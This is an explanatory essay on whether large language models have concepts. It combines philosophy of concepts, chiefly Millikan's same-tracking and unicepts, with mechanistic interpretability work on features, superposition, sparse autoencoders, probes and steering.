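# Do Large Language Models Have Concepts?

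## What is a concept, and what is a feature?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, write fluently about bridges, diseases and marriages. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether the models have concepts of these things in the sense that people do. Part of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in that field have found internal states, called features, that respond to the same person, kind of thing or property across many wordings and languages. Some philosophers hold that features serve some of the functions in a model that concepts serve in people. Others reply that a system can track a thing without having a concept of it, or can have the concept and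 still understand very little.

"Concept" and "feature" are both terms of art, and each has more than one meaning in the fields that use it.

### Concepts and conceptions

A concept, in the sense now standard in philosophy and cognitive science, is a mental representation that refers to an individual, a kind or a property and can serve as an element of thoughts. Somebody who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use the concept of birds again to think that birds have feathers. Besides kinds, people have concepts of individuals (Ursula von der Leyen), properties (length) and abstract things (the number seven). On this view, a concept is physical, like a printed word. It is a type of brain state, and a new instance of the concept of birds occurs each time the thinker has birds in mind.

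Some states sort things into categories without being concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", so something in their hearing must sort sounds into those two classes. But a person can do this without ever thinking about the sound "r". Many philosophers also hold that a thinker must be able to recombine concepts freely, a requirement Gareth Evans called the generality constraint.

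Psychologists have often used the word "concept" differently, to mean the body of information a person uses to recognise things of a kind and reason about them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this information a conception, and the separate word prevents much confusion. One person's conception of Paris may include the fact that it is the capital of France, an image of the Eiffel Tower and a fondness for the city from a holiday there. Another person may know only that it is a city somewhere in Europe. Their conceptions hardly overlap, but both people have a concept of Paris, because each has a representation that refers to Paris and can be used in thoughts about it.

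The classic psychological theories of concepts are, in these terms, mostly theories of conceptions.

The oldest theory of concepts holds that people store definitions, which are conditions that every member of a category must meet and that together suffice for membership. The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried adult man. Few everyday words can be defined this way. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game", for which he could find no condition that card games, ball games and solitary games all meet.

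In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch took up Wittgenstein's point and proposed that people store a prototype, a set of properties that members of a category typically have. Penguins do not fly, but they have enough of the other properties typical of birds to count as birds, though atypical ones. Experiments confirmed the theory's prediction that people take longer to classify atypical members and make more mistakes with them.

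According to the exemplar theory, a person remembers particular instances and compares new things with them. Someone who remembers a metal spoon and a wooden spoon recognises an unfamiliar plastic utensil as a spoon because it resembles one of them, and needs no summary of what spoons are like in general.

Developmental psychologists then found that people also use small theories about what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Frank Keil told children about an animal that was born a skunk and later came to look and behave like a cat, and they reliably said it was still a skunk. Neither a prototype nor a set of remembered skunks explains that answer, because the animal now resembles a cat. The children seem to assume that skunks have a hidden nature that normally produces their appearance.

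Most researchers now accept that people store prototypes, exemplars and theories, even for a single subject matter, and use whichever suits the occasion. Someone who plans to hunt birds recalls different information about them than someone who plans to keep one as a pet. Edouard Machery concluded from this variety that psychology should drop the notion of a concept. The more common response has been to keep the word "concept" for the representation that gives access to a mixed store of information, and to call the store the "conception".

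### What a concept refers to

People turned out to store varied information about things like water, rather than definitions. A definition would have explained both how a thinker recognises water and what their concept of water refers to, which would be whatever met the definition. Without definitions, that link between recognition and reference no longer holds, and a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam gave an independent reason to think it never did.

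In 1973, Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, lakes and drinking glasses is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. On each planet lives a thinker who knows no chemistry, and the two are alike in every internal respect that matters. Both would describe the liquid as clear, drinkable and likely to fall as rain. Yet the Earth thinker's concept refers to H2O, and the twin's refers to XYZ. Since their conceptions match but their concepts differ in reference, something outside the two thinkers must make the difference, a position philosophers call externalism.

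People can therefore be badly wrong about the things their concepts refer to. If a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh muscle, his belief is false because his concept still refers to arthritis, which affects joints. The phrase "picking out" obscures this distinction between reference and judgment. It can mean that a concept refers to all the instances of a kind, or that a thinker judges a particular thing to be an instance, which the thinker can get wrong.

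Externalists disagree about which relation to the world fixes reference. Millikan thinks the relation is historical. On her view, a concept refers to the thing that explains, through natural selection or learning, why the habit of using that concept persisted. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor thought reference depends mainly on a privileged connection through which the thinker's internal state carries information about the thing. On both approaches, the conception still keeps the thinker in touch with the thing, but it does not determine which thing the concept refers to.

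We can't tell concepts apart by reference alone either. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept of the bright body they saw in the evening and another of the one they saw in the morning, and did not realise that both referred to Venus. Someone in that position keeps two separate sets of information about one planet, so learning something about the morning star does not change their beliefs about the evening star.

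To tell whether any state inside a language model refers to arthritis, we have to examine the model's internal states and their relation to the world. The model's mistakes about arthritis do not show that it lacks the concept, just as the patient's mistake does not show that he lacks it. By the same reasoning, many true sentences about arthritis do not show that any of the model's states refers to the disease.

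### From text to activation vectors

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it holds while processing a token.

Nearly all present language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes the total on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the activation vector after a given layer as a running sum:

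h = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + …

Here h₀ is the vector for the bare token, and each bracket is one layer's contribution. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. The token "bank" therefore starts with the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers, and the two vectors diverge as attention adds information from the surrounding words.

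At the end the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give the usual formula:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The model computes the vector f(x) from the text x, and g(y) is a fixed vector for the candidate token y. Their dot product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, is large when they point the same way. The denominator sums over all candidates y′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the only candidates are "Paris", "London" and "Rome", with dot products of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

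During training, a program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal weights to make that token more probable. Nobody writes in any rules about towers or cities. In principle, a system could do fairly well at this task by counting which words follow which, for example how often "dog" and how often "cat" follows "The best pet is a". In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that models can do better at it than counting allows. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, and they continue differently from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge. A model that uses a single internal state for all references to one bridge, and a separate state for the other, will predict better. This is a reason to expect such states in a well-trained model, but experiments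 are needed to find out whether a given model has them.

### Features as directions

In language models, such a state usually can't be found in a single neuron (one entry in an activation vector), although that is the natural place to look. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

Most work therefore looks for directions. An activation vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can involve all the neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of that direction strengthens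 the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with an older finding about vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction. The paper adds that only the step from features to activation vector is linear in this way, and that the network can compute the features from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

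The evidence supports a modest form of the hypothesis. Researchers have found that a single direction captures many properties well, and that many interventions along single directions change a model's output as expected. They have also found cases where the relevant structure is a curve or a set of interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues review both kinds of evidence and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

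### Superposition

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. A model that writes about every area of human life seems to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit them in by using directions that aren't all at right angles.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−1/2, 0.866) and (−1/2, −0.866), which are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). The dot product of this vector with each feature's direction gives a reading for that feature. The first reading is 1, which is correct, but the other two are −0.5, although neither feature is present. This false signal is called interference. Changing negative readings to zero and leaving positive ones alone removes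 it, giving 1, 0 and 0. Neural networks often apply this operation, which is called ReLU.

This compression depends on features being rare. When the first and second features are both on, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.866), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the threshold, both features still register, but at half their true strength. When all three are on, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and none of them registers. The compression loses little information when features seldom occur together, and most things a text might be about are absent from most texts.

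Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, which develops Claude, showed that small networks learn this arrangement in training. They generated artificial data in which each of twenty features was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to compress the twenty values into five dimensions and then recover them, and training penalized errors more heavily on features that the researchers had marked as important. A network without a ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU did the same when the features were usually nonzero. As the researchers made the features zero more often, the ReLU network began to store more than five. It first arranged features in pairs that point in opposite directions, so that each puts only a negative signal on the other, and then in other shapes, including the triangle.

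Interference is a smaller problem in large models than the triangle suggests. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a dot product of only about 0.01 in size, so a very large number of directions can coexist with slight interference. A threshold at zero does not remove the positive part of this interference, but a network can subtract a small constant from each reading before applying the threshold.

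This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. If it were true, we would expect to see polysemantic neurons, but these can arise for other reasons, even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

### How researchers find features

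If features overlap, nobody can read them off the neurons, and nobody knows in advance which directions to try. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches for them. Researchers record activation vectors from the model on a large body of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

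Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the d's are the dictionary directions, b is a constant vector, and each weight fᵢ(x) records how active feature i is on this input. The autoencoder computes the weights from x with a linear step and a ReLU, so none of them is negative. The dictionary has many more entries than x has dimensions. Training adjusts both the directions and the rule for the weights so as to make this loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

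loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Training lowers the squared error by making the reconstruction more accurate. It lowers the penalty, whose strength the researchers set with λ, by using less total weight, which in practice means using fewer directions. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the weights tiny and the directions long.

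The three directions from the triangle show why the penalty matters. The vector (1, 0) equals the first direction taken once, but it also equals twice the first direction plus the second plus the third. Both reconstructions have zero squared error, but the penalty is λ for the sparse one and 4λ for the other. The penalty also shrinks the weights. If the autoencoder uses only the first direction, with weight w, the loss is (1 − w)² + λw, which is smallest at w = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder assigns a weight of 0.9 to a feature whose true strength is 1. Barez and colleagues describe several later designs that avoid this shrinkage. One of them drops the penalty, keeps a fixed number of the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

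Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method with the penalty to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the directions were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

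The directions come without names, so researchers label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active and proposing a description, such as "transit infrastructure". Templeton and colleagues tested a few such descriptions by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each one fitted about a thousand passages on which its direction was active. They found it harder to measure whether a direction is active on all the passages that fit its description. Researchers also disagree about how much the directions reflect the model and how much they reflect the method used to find them.

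A probe instead starts with a property the researcher has already chosen. To probe for sentiment, for example, the researcher collects activation vectors from one layer of the model for texts known to be positive or negative, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest classifier multiplies the vector by a set of weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the property can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not use it in later processing. In a 2021 paper, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe extracts a property and how much the model's performance depends on it. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend assigning labels at random as a control and checking how well the same kind of probe learns them.

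Steering tests for that dependence. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation vector, changing h to h + αv as the model runs, and observes the output. The direction may come from an autoencoder's dictionary, the weights of a probe, or a difference of averages, such as the average activation vector on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it fulfils. In a variant, the researcher fixes a feature at a chosen value. Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form. A mere correlate with no influence on the output could not have had that effect. However, adding one direction can disturb several features, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

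### What engineers mean by "concept" and "feature"

Technical papers use both "concept" and "feature" in more than one sense. In *Position*, a paper about what interpretability research can justifiably conclude, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four uses of "feature" in their field: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task). A neighbouring field, causal representation learning, works with latent factors, which are hidden variables assumed to have produced the data. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they could not define "feature" to their satisfaction. They considered three working definitions and advised against settling on one too early.

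| Source | Term | What the term covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | feature | a property of the input to which a large enough network would devote a neuron |
| Templeton and colleagues | feature | a meaningful concept with its own direction; also a unit in the autoencoder |
| Joshi and colleagues | feature | any subspace of a layer's representation, meaningful or not |
| Barez and colleagues | feature | a structure in activation space that predicts and affects the expression of a concept |
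| Barez and colleagues | concept | a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts |
| Liu and colleagues | concept | a discrete hidden variable behind a text, such as its tense, sentiment or topic |

None of these definitions of "concept" is the one philosophers use. For Liu and colleagues, a concept such as tense is a variable in the process that generates text, and it exists independently of any language model. To extract a concept from a model, they use its activation vectors to estimate how probable each value of the variable is, given the text so far. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the vectors are approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of such probabilities. This result concerns what information the vectors carry, and leaves open whether any state of the model refers to the past or takes part in anything that deserves to be called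 thought. Barez and colleagues deliberately define "concept" even more loosely, to allow for units that have no human name, and their definition, read literally, would include a postcode.

A claim that "the model has a concept of X" may therefore mean that a probe can predict X, that a dictionary contains a direction people have labelled X, or that a push along some direction makes the model write about X. These are different findings and need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers in their field often write as if they had found what a model really represents when they have shown only that a probe predicts a label. Even steering, the strongest of these findings, shows only that a direction influences output. A philosopher will still ask what the state refers to, what makes it correct or mistaken to apply it, and whether it can be part of a thought.

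The philosophical vocabulary at least helps us decide where in a model to look. If a model has a feature for Michael Jordan, that feature would be a candidate for the concept, the recurring representation. The information that he played basketball would belong to the conception, and the model would hold it in the learned connections through which the Jordan feature increases the activity of other features. Beckmann and Queloz make much the same distinction, assigning features to what they call conceptual understanding and the factual links between features to a further level. They claim only that features are functional analogues of concepts, states that serve some of the functions concepts serve in people. The function they have in mind is bringing the many appearances and descriptions of one thing under a single representation, which Millikan calls same-tracking.

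## What is same-tracking, and why might features count as doing it?

Ruth Millikan's theory of concepts starts from a problem that any learning animal faces. An animal learns about a thing on one occasion so that it can use the knowledge on another. This is useful because most of a thing's properties are hidden most of the time. You can't tell that sugar is sweet until you taste it, and a cat scratches only when disturbed. But to use what it has learned, the animal must recognise the thing again, often by different properties from those it noticed before. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, called this a sort of paradox, because the reason for remembering what a thing is like also makes the memory hard to apply.

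Millikan illustrated the problem with yogurt. Suppose you are hungry, and you have learned that yogurt makes a good snack and that your refrigerator contains yogurt. You will go to the refrigerator only if you grasp that both facts concern the same stuff. If your mind represented yogurt with a heart in one fact and a diamond in the other, with nothing linking the two symbols, you would not go. Millikan first called the skill of making this connection "reidentifying" and later "same-tracking". She takes it to be the core of having a concept.

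### Real kinds

Tracking is useful only for some things. In 1998 Millikan used Aristotle's word "substance" for anything with properties that a learner can discover on one encounter and expect to find on others. Substances include individual people and objects, stuffs such as milk, and kinds such as mice. Somebody who sees one cat eat fish can expect other cats to eat fish, and somebody who learns that Xavier knows Greek can expect him to know it next week. Other discoveries, such as a cat's colour or whether Xavier is awake, do not carry over. Some categories don't support this kind of learning. Studying red squares, for example, teaches a learner nothing beyond what they could find out separately about red things and about square things.

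In Millikan's sense, a kind is real only if there is a reason its members resemble one another. Samples of a chemical substance are alike because they share an inner structure. Dogs are alike because they descend from other dogs, and many artefacts are alike because makers copy earlier designs. Chairs have similar dimensions because human limbs do. Individuals fit the same pattern. Xavier today is like Xavier yesterday because today's Xavier developed out of yesterday's.

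In her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan pictured a graph with a dimension for every property and a dot for every physical object. According to *Summary Notes*, a digest by Bar-On that Millikan edited, most of the graph would be empty and the dots would gather in clumps, such as one for rabbits and another for Gothic cathedrals. The clumps have uneven edges, and there need not be a definition that fits everything in a clump and nothing else. But the clumps exist even if nobody can say where they end, so a thought can refer to the rabbit clump without describing it, much as a name refers to a person.

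### Reference without definition

When Millikan's mother was three, she insisted that her father was Uncle Albert, because he had come home without his beard. Millikan thinks this was plainly a mistake. It would not have been one if a child's concept referred to whatever she is inclined to apply it to, because her concept of Uncle Albert would then have referred to both men. The linguist George Lakoff cited two-year-olds who call lions "kitty" as evidence that young children have different categories from adults. Millikan similarly replies that perhaps they take lions to be cats grown big and need practice in recognising cats, just as a child who wobbles on a bicycle has partly learned to ride it rather than learned some other skill.

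In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) argues that a concept is an ability, and people can have an ability that sometimes fails them, as people who can walk sometimes trip. Because people can misapply a concept, we can't tell what it is a concept of from the things they apply it to. On Millikan's view, a concept is of cats because the thinker has been tracking and learning about cats, and because dealings with cats shaped the thinker's ways of recognising them. Sometimes a thinker could be tracking more than one thing in a single encounter. A student who dissects a frog named Kermit is tracking frogs if she applies what she finds to frogs in general, and Kermit if she applies it only to him.

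In *Unicepts*, a blog post that presents the proposal of *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan adds an argument against shared definitions, based on how children learn words. A child learns about 40,000 words in fourteen years. If each had a shared definition, adults would have to pass on 40,000 definitions without knowing how they did it. Philosophers who analyse concepts for a living would have learned these definitions as children too, yet they still disagree about what "knowledge" and "freedom" mean.

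Colin Allen raised a difficulty in a commentary printed with Millikan's 1998 paper. Infant vervet monkeys give the eagle alarm call to many things overhead, including falling leaves. As they grow up, they reserve it for the birds of prey that hunt vervets. The infants may have had a concept of those birds all along and improved at recognising them, or they may have begun with a concept of things that move in the sky and later replaced it. Allen granted that Millikan could give the first explanation, since the danger from real predators governs the learning, but he asked what observation could count against it.

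### Unitrackers and unicepts

Millikan's earlier work treated a concept as one ability, but *Beyond Concepts* divides it into two parts, a unitracker and a unicept. A unitracker is a mechanism that recognises one thing by its many signs. A unicept is one person's store of information about that thing, which the unitracker supplies. You can recognise your brother by his face, his footsteps, his handwriting or a mention of his name. One unitracker covers all of these methods, and whatever you learn through them goes into one unicept. A review of *Beyond Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of someone who sees a lion outside its cage and then hears an angry roar. To conclude that an angry lion is on the loose, the person must treat the sight and the roar as information about one animal.

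Millikan says too little is known about the brain to guess how it realises a unicept. As a metaphor, she suggests a node in a vast network, linked to the unicepts of the properties and relations that the person takes the thing to have. Different links become active on different occasions, so a person can think of the same thing in many ways. In a review of *Beyond Concepts*, Akagi (2019) remarks that Millikan leaves readers to judge whether real animals have anything like unicepts. The *Notre Dame* reviewer adds that she uses "unicept" sometimes for the link that holds the stored information together, sometimes for a whole faculty, and most often for an element of a belief.

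Unicepts are private. If two people recognise cats by different signs and know different things about them, their unicepts have nothing in common except that both are of cats. Millikan infers that there is no single concept of a cat for them to share, which is why she wants to replace concepts. The *Notre Dame* reviewer objects that a difference in methods does not by itself make a different unicept, even between two people, because one person's unicept for the lion stays the same when she switches from sight to hearing. Shea, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, proposes that Millikan has shown what concepts are like and need not say that she has replaced them. This reading suits anyone who already defines a concept as a recurring representation that refers to something. A unicept is then one person's concept of a thing, together with that person's conception of it.

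Tracking can also occur without a unicept. A lemon looks much the same yellow in sunlight and in lamplight because the visual system corrects for the lighting. It thus tracks a colour through very different stimulations and uses the result to help recognise lemons, but it need not store any information about yellow. Bar-On lists several such mechanisms, including those that detect the edges of objects. Adults who think about yellow also have a unicept of it, but people can recognise lemons without using that unicept.

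Millikan proposes that the human mind tests its unitrackers by looking for contradictions, since nobody can compare a thought directly with the thing it is about. If two ways of recognising a person keep producing incompatible judgments about her, they are probably not tracking one person, and at least one of them needs adjusting. The test requires a thinker who can represent a thing as lacking a property, since otherwise no two judgments would conflict. Shea finds this plausible but notes that psychologists have hardly investigated whether people have such a mechanism. He also asks whether tests of coherence could give a definite reference to every thought, including thoughts about things like a short-lived musical genre.

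### Redundancy and equivocation

Millikan calls two unicepts redundant when one person has both for the same thing. Her example is the morning star and the evening star. A thinker with redundant unicepts can believe a contradiction without being irrational. Suppose Johnny thinks that Cicero was bald and that Tully was not, although both names refer to the same Roman. Johnny is not being illogical, because he does not represent the two beliefs as being about one man.

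The opposite failure is equivocation, in which one unicept collects information about two things. Millikan's example is the concept of weight before physicists distinguished weight from mass. The confusion does little harm near the Earth's surface, where weight is nearly proportional to mass. On the Moon, however, a stone would have the same mass but only about a sixth of its weight on Earth. If someone with the old concept asked whether the stone's "weight" had changed, the question would have no single answer. People can also have one unicept for two individuals, as when someone mixes up twins and credits each with what the other has done.

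Bar-On traces equivocation to the way unitrackers acquire their targets. A unitracker is supposed to track whatever set it going, and also to keep tracking the thing it has been gathering information about. These are usually the same. Goslings follow the first moving thing they see, which is normally their mother. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got some goslings to follow his boots, the target became ambiguous, because the mechanism exists to track mothers but the boots had set it going. A unicept can also have no target, like a child's unicept of Santa Claus.

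### Language as a source of information

People can think about many things that they could not recognise if they met them. Few people who aren't chemists could identify molybdenum, and nobody alive has met Aristotle. If a concept is an ability to recognise something, these cases look like counterexamples. Millikan replies that people recognise such things through words. Rain looks a certain way through a window and sounds a certain way on a roof. Among English speakers, it also has another sound, "It's raining!" In each case, a signal carries information about the rain to someone, who comes to believe that it is raining. One might object that in the last case the person hears only a sentence, but Millikan answers that by the same reasoning a television viewer sees only a screen, never the newsreader.

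She allows that speech and perception differ in two ways. Someone who sees rain also sees where it is relative to them, which a sentence does not usually convey, though neither does a recorded television programme. Sentences are also false far more often than vision is mistaken. She cites work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert to show that people nevertheless take in speech much as they take in sights. People tend to believe what they hear or read unless they make an effort to doubt it, and they believe more of it while busy with another task, such as counting backwards by threes.

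A word can therefore be enough to give somebody a concept. Millikan tells her readers that mentioning African dormice has just given them a concept of African dormice, if they didn't already have one. They can now wonder about the animals and collect facts about them under that name. They do need to have gathered that a dormouse is an animal, because Millikan thinks that having a concept of a thing includes some grasp of which questions make sense about it. It makes sense to ask how tall somebody's mother is, for example, but not how tall gold is.

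Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned English from words spelled into her hand and later read and wrote a great deal. She mentioned clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Millikan asks whether Keller expressed the same concepts with these words as other English speakers do. If each word came with a particular way of recognising or imagining its object, then she did not, and perhaps she was not really writing English. Millikan concludes that Keller thought about the same things as everyone else in quite different ways. The case is good evidence that concepts of clouds need not depend on sight, but weaker evidence that language alone could be enough, because Keller could also touch, taste and smell.

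One problem remains, which Millikan raised herself. A child who sees a cat can follow it around the room and discover new ways of recognising it, but someone who hears a word for something distant has nothing to follow. Her solution relies on the word being the same each time. A hearer can tell by its sound that a name has come up again, and a name stays in use because it usually carries information about one thing. By recognising the name, the hearer can start collecting information about that thing.

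### The argument about features

Beckmann and Queloz apply the notion of same-tracking to language models. They do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. A model predicts text better if it brings different descriptions of one thing under a single internal state.
2. Trained models form features that do this.
3. Bringing the different appearances and descriptions of one thing under a single representation is a core function of concepts.
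4. So these features are functional analogues of concepts.

The first premise, a claim about the training task, is plausible even before we look at any data, but whether it holds for a given pair of descriptions depends on the training texts. A model that connects "the orange bridge in SF" with the Golden Gate Bridge can supply the name when someone asks for it. Beckmann and Queloz add that a model will never learn a distinction that never helps it to predict. They compare this to the philosopher John Dewey's view that the test of an idea lies in the consequences of acting on it.

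The premise also predicts when same-tracking will fail, though Beckmann and Queloz do not spell this out. If all the training texts say the same things about two villages, telling them apart would not help the model predict text, so it could end up with one equivocal feature for both. Or suppose a novelist also publishes crime stories under a pen name, and no text connects the two careers. Uniting the names would help the model little, and two redundant features would suffice. Researchers could test both predictions by training models on texts they had written for the purpose.

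The second premise, that models have features that unite descriptions, is an entirely empirical claim. Beckmann and Queloz apply three criteria to a candidate feature. It must respond to the same thing under various descriptions, respond most strongly to that thing alone, and change what the model writes when its activation is raised. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

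The third premise is philosophical and relies on Millikan. A philosopher who thinks concepts exist mainly to classify things, or to serve as steps in inference, could accept the experimental results and still deny that features perform the most important function of concepts.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first premise explains why training would produce features that unite descriptions, which gives a reason to think that uniting descriptions is what the features are for. A follower of Millikan needs that reason because, on her view, a state can have an effect without having the function of producing it. Whether training can give a feature a function in her sense is a separate question.

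### What "functional analogue" means

Biologists call the wings of birds and insects analogous because they do the same job, despite their different structures and separate origins. Beckmann and Queloz use "functional analogue" in much the same way. They claim that some features unite the descriptions of a thing and that the model uses the result. They do not claim that features resemble human concepts in structure, or that a model has thoughts or experiences like ours. They do say that such features give a model "conceptual understanding", the first of three kinds of understanding they distinguish, but they define it narrowly, as a grasp of the connections between a thing's manifestations.

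They also do not think that every feature is an analogue of a concept. Some features respond to things people have no word for. Others concern producing text, such as recognising a request for a summary or declining to answer.

The phrase "functional analogue of a concept" applies too easily. A library catalogue lists books by Samuel Clemens and Mark Twain under one heading, which unites two names for one man and affects which books a reader finds. If uniting descriptions is enough, the heading is a functional analogue of a concept. A model differs from the catalogue in that it can respond to a description nobody has written before, while the catalogue can unite only the names a librarian has entered. In this respect the model is more like a person, who can recognise a friend from an angle they have never seen. But how interesting the argument is still depends on how much else features do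 that concepts do.

### Unitracker, unicept or neither?

Beckmann and Queloz cite Millikan for the idea of same-tracking, but in their case for features they do not say whether a feature corresponds to a unitracker or to a unicept. Comparing the two theories suggests that each part of Millikan's account has a different counterpart in the model. The closest counterpart to a unitracker is the set of learned weights in earlier layers that makes the feature active when a text mentions the bridge. The direction itself is like a unicept in the sense of an element of a belief, because it recurs whenever the bridge is discussed. The closest counterpart to the store of information is the set of connections through which the feature makes other features more active, such as one for San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz say that the feature is encoded in the weights that make parts of the model respond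 to certain inputs, so their use of "feature" also covers part of the unitracker.

Features fit the description of same-tracking least well when it comes to collecting information. A person who hears that the bridge will be closed on Sunday adds this to what they already know about it. A model can use the same news for the rest of a conversation, because attention carries it forward from the earlier tokens. But a model usually collects lasting information only during training. Its weights stay fixed afterward, so the news is gone when the next conversation begins. This does not obviously disqualify the feature, since people who lose the ability to form new memories still have concepts of their old friends.

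The lemon example raises a more serious difficulty, because the visual system tracks yellow without storing anything about yellow. Tracking therefore does not guarantee a unicept, even on Millikan's own theory. A language model might likewise have a feature that responds to all French text and helps the model continue in French, but doesn't connect to any facts about French. To resemble a unicept, a feature for the bridge must also lead to information about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz discuss such factual links under their second kind of understanding, but Millikan makes them part of having a concept, because she defines a concept of a thing as a capacity to represent it in order to gather information, draw inferences and guide action. By her standard, the third premise describes a necessary but not sufficient condition for having a concept.

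### The bridge, or talk of the bridge?

The feature that activates when a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge might be tracking the bridge itself or only talk of it. Beckmann and Queloz interpret the strength of such a feature as a measure of how much the input gives evidence of the bridge, or makes it salient, for prediction. This interpretation is compatible with both possibilities.

If speech is a medium like light, then someone who recognises talk about a thing has recognised the thing, and the same might be true of a model. But Millikan also says that a listener can attend to the sentence instead, and her example of the frog suggests that we can tell which of the two a learner is tracking by looking at where it applies what it has learned. A driver who reads that the bridge charges a toll brings money, whereas a model that has only been predicting text applies the same information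 to further text. By this test, the model seems to be tracking talk, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that how a model sorts its inputs is entirely subordinate to producing the right outputs.

On the other hand, thousands of writers agree that the bridge is orange and spans a strait because there is one such bridge and some of them have seen it. Millikan explains why names survive in the same way: people who use a name keep agreeing with one another because a single thing accounts for their agreement. A feature that improves prediction by exploiting this agreement therefore owes its usefulness indirectly to the bridge.

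The two answers differ on Santa Claus. Texts about him agree well enough for a feature to unite them, and that feature would track talk about Santa Claus well, but it could not track Santa Claus himself because he does not exist. The answers also differ on common errors. Suppose that most texts gave the wrong height for the bridge. A feature that led the model to repeat the wrong figure would track talk about the bridge well but supply misinformation about the bridge itself. A feature can unite the same passages under either description, so we cannot tell from same-tracking alone which description is correct.

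### What the argument leaves out

Real kinds are central to Millikan's theory, but Beckmann and Queloz's argument does not require features to track them. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Little of what we learn about ferries applies to wormholes, so this group is a poor candidate for a real kind. Millikan could still allow a unicept of the property its members share, being a way to get across, because her theory also includes unicepts of properties.

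The argument also has no counterpart to the search for contradictions. Training tunes a model using its prediction errors, which, like contradictions, are available to a learner that cannot inspect the thing itself. But while incompatible beliefs about the bridge give a person reason to suspect confusion, a model that has read two groups of writers who disagree can predict both correctly, and training will not penalise it for the conflict.

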